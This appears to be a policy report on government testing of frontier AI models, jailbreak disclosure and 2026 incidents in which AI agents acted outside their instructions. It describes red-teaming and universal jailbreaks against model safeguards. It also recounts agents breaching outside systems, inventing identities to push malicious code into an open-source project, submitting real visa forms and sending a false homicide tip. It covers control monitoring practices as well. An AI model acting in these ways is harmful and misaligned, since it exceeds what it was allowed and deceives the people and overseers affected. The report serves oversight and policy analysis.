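The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. The new terms reflect the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had by then completed more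 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Officials have publicly described some of the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, adds that developers provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, that testing can take place in classified settings, and that evaluators from several agencies can take part. Testers want safeguards reduced or removed because they can hide what a model can do, and someone may later bypass them. In a classified setting, testers can also compare the model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

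The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot force a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. As with other findings that developers volunteer, an agency can probably keep the test results from the public, but developers have no general promise that regulators will not use them.

### From finding to fix in 2025

The most detailed accounts of how a finding moves through this system are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day. Both describe months of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Much of this work was a search for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because they work for a wide range of harmful requests.

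| Step | CAISI and OpenAI | UK AISI and OpenAI | Both institutes and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Filters that screen requests to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models without some guardrails, internal policies | Prototype safeguards, unprotected models, lists of known weaknesses |
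| Findings | Two security flaws | More than a dozen detailed reports | "A range of vulnerabilities", with no total given |
| Contact | Immediate report | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact at critical times |
| Fix | Within one business day | Changes to the product, enforcement and training; no times given | Patches and one redesign; no times given |
| Retest | Not stated | Repeated rounds | Several versions tested in turn |

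The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. After more work, they built an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about it. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked but red-teamed the product after release, so the public may already have been using an agent with these flaws.

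UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that it would not interrupt the tests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak. They also set off many warnings while developing one, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

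Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its filters, so they could see how close each attempt came to getting through. One jailbreak they found led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, and Anthropic recommends continued testing rather than a single check before launch.

These accounts are good evidence that private reports can lead to quick repairs. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and they had little reason to mention those they disputed or left unfixed. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the work in a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST did much the same on 25 September. When the FAA let airlines report their own violations, auditors could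 open the files and count the cases that had no recorded follow-up, but nobody has published a similar count for AI.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers would deal with the government before releasing their most advanced models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) nevertheless opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation."

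Under the order, the government can have up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

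According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits. But ten days after signing it, the administration used export-control law to force a developer to withdraw a model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks.

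Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic also told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

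On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

A confidential finding therefore did lead to the suspension, but it came from another company, Amazon, and went to senior officials, outside CAISI's testing. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not share details of such discussions. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials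 suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Administration officials said they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei argued during the calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

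The export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Since Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

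Anthropic then tested how much the jailbreak had added. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. She thought the researchers had asked for help that any network defender might need. A source familiar with the government's thinking, however, told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the warning seriously.

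To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a "fragile truce". In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had made "significant progress".

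Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for suspending the model looks weak. The public has only the account of the company being tested. An assessment published by CAISI would settle what its testers concluded.

The controls lasted 18 days, whereas OpenAI had fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The times are not directly comparable because the problems were different. But CAISI reported its finding straight to the company that could fix the product, while Amazon's report led to a dispute between a chief executive and senior officials who had no agreed way to measure how serious the reported problem was.

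Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks. Its first proposal had four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people can find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. The scale could also help the government decide when to act, though it would be more credible if the companies did not grade their own products.

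Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers longer early access and assign its own engineers to work with them. These promises would make communication two-way, but Anthropic committed only to act "quickly" and set no deadline in hours or days.

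### How voluntary is the testing?

The suspension made the arrangement look less voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime." *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

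On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It had no such process available in June. Under such a statute, a developer would know what evidence could stop a launch and how to challenge the decision.

Anthropic also had reason to wonder about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms allowing the use of its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the suspension was related to that dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about security. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the directive could discourage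 AI companies from being open with the government.

That warning matters for CAISI, even though CAISI does not appear to have started the dispute. Developers give its testers unprotected models and details of the models' weaknesses. A company that expects officials to respond to a narrow jailbreak with a worldwide shutdown may still submit its model, but it has a reason to provide less of this access and information.

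### The unpublished framework and the White House

The framework Trump ordered in June was still secret in August. Semafor reported on 5 August that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. Developers would submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. According to Politico sources cited in the same column, the framework would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

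CAISI had meanwhile stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, by then called CAISSI.

The same report quotes two former government officials who said that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the centre's staff. Formally, the centre remains an independent division of the Commerce Department. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and an informal arrangement is hard to check. If their account is right, the staff who judge a model's safety now answer to the same White House that decides how to deal with its developer.

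The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives. Some people therefore welcome the White House's interest, which might bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

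### Britain names the models

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it published results on named models in August and September 2026. The August results came from a cybersecurity test in which its staff gave AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. They ran the test 122 times and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of these actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports these figures.

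In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, because UK AISI had removed protections that commercial users normally have. The runs do show that the model could act this way without those protections, and that the test was not properly contained.

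Publication put some pressure on Anthropic. The company acknowledged that both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. In a later Anthropic simulation, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

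Anthropic declined to provide Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before its release. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern in the British government. There is no public evidence that the decision was a punishment for the August report. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, although UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The Cabinet Office said that the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together.

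Whatever the reason, UK AISI lost the chance to influence the model before anyone used it, and it had no legal power to insist on testing before release. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill has to consider, before publishing embarrassing findings, whether the developer will let it test the next model.

### Who should see the results

Secrecy is easiest to defend on security grounds, at least while a jailbreak remains unfixed. Semafor's columnist adds that the framework may mainly help the government prepare for new cyberattack and defence capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also argues that critics overestimate what officials are hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

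Developers also have practical reasons to want confidentiality. They gave CAISI and UK AISI internal documents that would help a rival or a hacker, and both companies say this deeper access helped the testers find more serious flaws. Neither company would be likely to share the same material if it expected the testers to publish it.

Safety advocates answer that the public cannot trust a test whose methods and results are both secret. The Semafor column describes how they compare AI with medicines and cars, whose safety tests are not secret. For example, US regulators publish crash-test results, so buyers can compare cars and engineers can question the method. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such government roles. Secrecy makes it difficult to know whether the government has these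 experts, or whether anyone listens to them.

Companies can also use secrecy to keep findings from the government. Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, describe how this happens in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if the researchers sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements forbid researchers to reveal their findings without the company's consent, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds that a model will help make a biological weapon may therefore be unable to warn CAISI, or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

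Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the severity of these findings themselves, often by criteria they do not publish, and have a reason to grade them low. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a problem is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Both work in the field they want to reform, and their evidence comes partly from personal experience. But the terms of the non-disclosure agreements are documented, and the quoted wording supports their claims.

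Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep the details of a finding private until the developer has had a reasonable time to make a fix. They want governments to be told from the start, and researchers to be free to describe the finding in general terms once that time has passed. Anthropic already allows something close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company became this open because the suspension put it under pressure.

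OpenAI also wants a stronger public evaluator. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in dealing with one national system instead of many state laws, but more money and staff would help CAISI whatever the company's motives.

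Security concerns justify hiding how a jailbreak works, at least until the developer has fixed it, but not whether a test took place, how serious the findings were or whether the developer fixed the problems. OpenAI and Anthropic published much of that information in 2025 without giving attackers much help. The need for candour is a better argument against publication, because a company can refuse to take part in testing, though a law requiring access to models would weaken that argument. Political pressure is a reason to publish more, because without CAISI's own findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has ignored a serious danger or, as Anthropic says happened in June, overreacted to a minor one.

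## Late notice of AI agent incidents in 2026

Other AI agents besides those in UK AISI's August test also acted outside their instructions in 2026. Agents that developers were training or testing repeatedly reached systems belonging to other organisations, which often learned of it weeks or months later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The executive estimates the true number at over 80, though a security company has an incentive to give a high estimate.

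Four incidents show where the delays occurred. The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage by Fortune.

In June, another OpenAI agent was collecting public health data in Australia when it opened private files at Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare insurance scheme. The files held general Medicare data, and the government said that, as far as it could tell, the agent had not obtained anyone's personal information.

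The other two incidents involved Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way and processed none of them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it claimed to have seen someone matching "the description" near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the message before any detective read it.

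| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Those affected heard | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; full OpenAI report on 26 August |
| OpenAI agent at Services Australia | June | August | Mid-September | September or October |
| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
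| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Accounts of the visa applications disagree about the year. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the opinion site PJ Media, dates 19 of the 20 applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. According to MeriTalk, the New York Times, which first reported the applications, placed all 20 between May and August 2026. 2026 seems more likely for all of them. If PJ Media is right, the State Department did not hear about most of them for more than 13 months.

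### Slow detection and slow notice

A developer may give late notice because it did not know what its agent had done, or because it knew and did not say so. The table separates these two cases.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | Unclear | Hugging Face noticed first |
| Services Australia | About 39–69 days | About 15–45 days | 84 days |
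| Visa application, May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 130–160 days |
| Visa applications, August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 38–68 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The ranges allow for missing dates. They assume that OpenAI told Australia on 15 September and that "late September" means the 21st to the 30th. The 84-day total comes from TechRadar.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases was in detecting the incidents. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting an AI model's false homicide tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after the model submitted it, so the police would have heard late even if the company had phoned them that day. If a spam filter had not caught the tip, detectives could have spent those weeks following a false lead.

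Anthropic had records of what its models did but did not search them for this kind of behaviour until July, when it began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Only later did it look at tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. As a result, Anthropic did not disclose a January 2026 break-in until September.

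A developer might also fail to follow up on warning signs, as NRC inspectors did at Davis-Besse. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its earlier break-ins, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the logs. They had already asked about the traffic on 10 August and said the company's reply did not address the question.

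The Services Australia breach is the clearest case of late notice. OpenAI knew about the breach in August but waited until September to report it, by writing to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

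OpenAI may have needed time to find out which files its agent had opened, which is a reason to send a short first notice and explain the causes later, as US nuclear operators do. A deadline of a few days from discovery would have given Australia its warning weeks earlier. Philadelphia would have heard only a few days earlier, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. To report cases like that one much sooner, developers would have to monitor their agents as they run, or at least check the records soon afterwards.

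Testing is also when close monitoring matters most. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic defended its tests by saying that nobody yet knows what an unreleased model can do. That uncertainty is as good a reason to watch models while they have internet access as it is to test them before release.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

The breach at Services Australia led to a rapid government review. Meanwhile, a parliamentary inquiry into AI asked the Australian Federal Police about its response. The police replied in writing that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Since the police had not investigated, their reply does not settle whether the agent's actions were legal under current law, as HeadTopics says they were.

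On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Under several of them, the government only has to consider a change, so accepting them does not mean it will make the change.

| Measure | Status on 10 November |
|---|---|
| An AI safety regulator that can test models and impose penalties | Decided; not yet set up |
| National AI standards with a proper route for reporting incidents | Promised by the end of 2026 |
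| Mandatory incident reporting | Announced as policy; deadline and legal form undecided |
| Some protection from penalties for companies that report on time | Expected; terms undecided |
| Six duties for AI companies, including managing serious risks and allowing independent tests | To be considered |
| Criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | To be considered |

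News reports differ on whether Australia has decided to make reporting mandatory. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, a Reuters report, states that Australia will require developers to report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian, says the recommendation is to consider such a requirement. Albanese's wording supports the Reuters account of the policy. He said that the recommendations included mandatory reporting and "consideration" of changes to criminal law, which suggests that he regarded only the second as open. But companies had no new legal duty that day, and the government had not fixed the reporting period.

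The period matters because warnings lose value quickly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a software weakness after someone detected it, and now take about 10 hours. Even if those figures are only roughly right, a notice sent 84 days after a breach does little to stop another attack through the same weakness.

Leniency for timely reports would resemble the bargains that the FAA offers airlines and the EPA offers factories. It could encourage developers to report quickly, provided that failing to report carries a real penalty. The new regulator would be able to penalise developers, so if it also receives their reports, companies will want clear limits on how it can use them. Australia also needs to decide where developers should send reports. OpenAI chose a poor address for its notice, but the government could have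 given developers a better one before the breach.

### The White House demand for reports

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its findings, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications and the police tip by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It said this "notification and remediation process is not optional," according to PJ Media.

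"Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. President Trump had announced the task force five days earlier, after six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

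The demand seems to have had little legal basis of its own. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement did not indicate the task force's authority. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. News reports of the statement do not identify a statute behind it either. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later, MeriTalk still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering.

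Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such laws mainly determine who pays after a product causes harm, and would not ordinarily require a developer to tell the State Department about an incomplete form that did no damage. California, New York and the European Union have set legal reporting deadlines for AI developers, but the task force does not enforce them.

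The 9 October statement is best understood as a political demand, but a developer would still be unwise to ignore it, because the people behind it have other ways to punish a company. In June, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, without relying on any AI reporting law. The task force also includes the head of an agency that can take companies to court.

Michael's job is to build a system that meets that demand. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. By 12 November, Michael and the rest of the task force were discussing progress on national standards for these reports. He will have to decide which incidents count, how soon developers must report them and who may see the reports.

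The last of these will be difficult. Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but he also called for candid discussions with developers. The FAA dealt with a similar conflict by having NASA collect pilots' reports. If developers send their reports to the task force, the chairman of the FTC may read them. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, his agency was already preparing for legal action over AI safety days after the accord. A developer considering a candid report will want to know whether Michael's office can pass it to the FTC.

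The government also wants to know about incidents that developers miss or keep quiet. Kupor said officials would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while the government kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. If those auditors sampled the records of agent tests, they might find a false police tip sooner than 72 days after an agent sent it.

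### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review calls them the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of AI agents.

In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that get past its operator's oversight or limits, which may be explicit rules or implicit policies. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident.

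A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system might be the victim. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition also extends beyond computer systems to cover an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, and the definition supports him, because the model was asked to complete a practice form and submitted a real one. The false police tip is less clear, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation. The better reading is that the model broke an implicit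 policy, since no sensible operator wants its agent to give the police false evidence, although a developer could argue that it broke no rule. Companies may still disagree about which actions are "significant", and Michael's standards would need to define the term if a legal duty depended on it.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In aviation, by contrast, a near miss is an event that came close to harming someone. The Philadelphia tip was a near miss in the aviation sense because of the spam filter. Under the US definition, it would still be a control incident if the agent had already broken an implicit policy. An example of a control near miss would be an agent that tries to open a real government form and finds the connection blocked.

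The agencies ask developers to keep enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. After an incident, the developer should preserve:

- the model's weights, along with intermediate versions from training;
- the test environment and its network logs;
- time-stamped records, protected against tampering, of the agent's actions and reasoning;
- actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected.

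The rejected actions are especially useful for studying near misses. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts, AI models from a different family to cross-check them, and the developer to look for similar behaviour in similar agents. Before restarting the agent, the developer should show that its improved controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it.

To detect incidents earlier, the practices recommend monitoring agents' actions and network connections, including in real time, and placing "canaries" in test environments, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it should not. These recommendations are the most relevant to Anthropic's delays, although the company would have needed a decoy or monitor that could detect an agent filling in an ordinary public form.

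Under the practices, developers should warn everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target, and send timelines and transcripts to the people dealing with the damage. Developers should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. They should explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as which systems it reached. CISA's automated feed of cyber threats often lacked this kind of context. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the final practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible," which leaves the developer to judge the date.

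TechRadar's columnist objects that the practices address the companies that run agents and do little for victims. Services Australia and the State Department, for example, were not training or testing an agent when one reached them. The columnist advises organisations to keep their own logs and check an agent's account of its actions. This is sensible, but a victim may be unable to tell whether a form came from an agent or a person. Philadelphia's police learned what they had received only when Anthropic told them.

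The detailed records also carry a legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show when a company found a problem and what its engineers knew, which would help someone suing or prosecuting it. A non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case the company calls "completely without merit". National Law Review notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to plan for it where appropriate. Such planning protects the company but could slow down the engineers who need to warn others.

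NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and to examine what AI companies need in order to share and report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind those plans, and some warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

### Liability relief for the organisations attacked

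The task force discussed legal relief on 12 November, but news reports differ on who would receive it. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, presents the proposal as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, describes an effort to help providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

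The evidence suggests that the proposed liability relief is for the organisations attacked. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes the task force as referring to organisations that had reasonable protections only a short time ago, which describes a company whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Reuters lists Michael's standards for AI developers separately from the relief. Even the official's remarks to Bloomberg concerned how agencies respond to cyber incidents, so the focus on AI companies may have come from the reporting. An AI developer might qualify if somebody else's agent hacked it, but the quoted wording does not cover a developer whose own agent did the hacking.

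Relief could bring in useful reports, because victims sometimes notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. But the economics of self-reporting suggests that the government should offer relief only to companies that report. Relief gives a bank no extra reason to report an attack if the bank would escape punishment for weak defences either way. The public accounts do not make clear whether relief would depend on a report.

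The proposal is only a recommendation, which regulatory agencies may not follow, and customers could still sue even if the agencies promised not to take enforcement action. Some victims could also rely on the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats while it remains in force. Developers have received no comparable offer for explaining how their own agents went wrong, although the White House told them a month earlier that they must report.

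### Deadlines for early 2027

On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the six companies that had signed the September accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. They will also announce by then their plans for introducing controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by that date.

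These steps could help developers find incidents sooner, especially if auditors check the records of agent tests. But none of the milestones CNA reports sets a deadline for telling victims or the government.

That may have to wait for the task force's own proposals, which are due in early 2027. Its 120 days end on 12 February if counted from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, as Stan does, or on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The task force has also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the task force may find it easier to propose voluntary reporting standards than a law requiring companies to report.

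## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Some AI developers already have a legal duty to report, whatever the White House task force proposes. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York has since finished its law. The California, New York and EU rules also cover some of what a developer learns before anyone is hurt.

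The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the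 Commission how it does so.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
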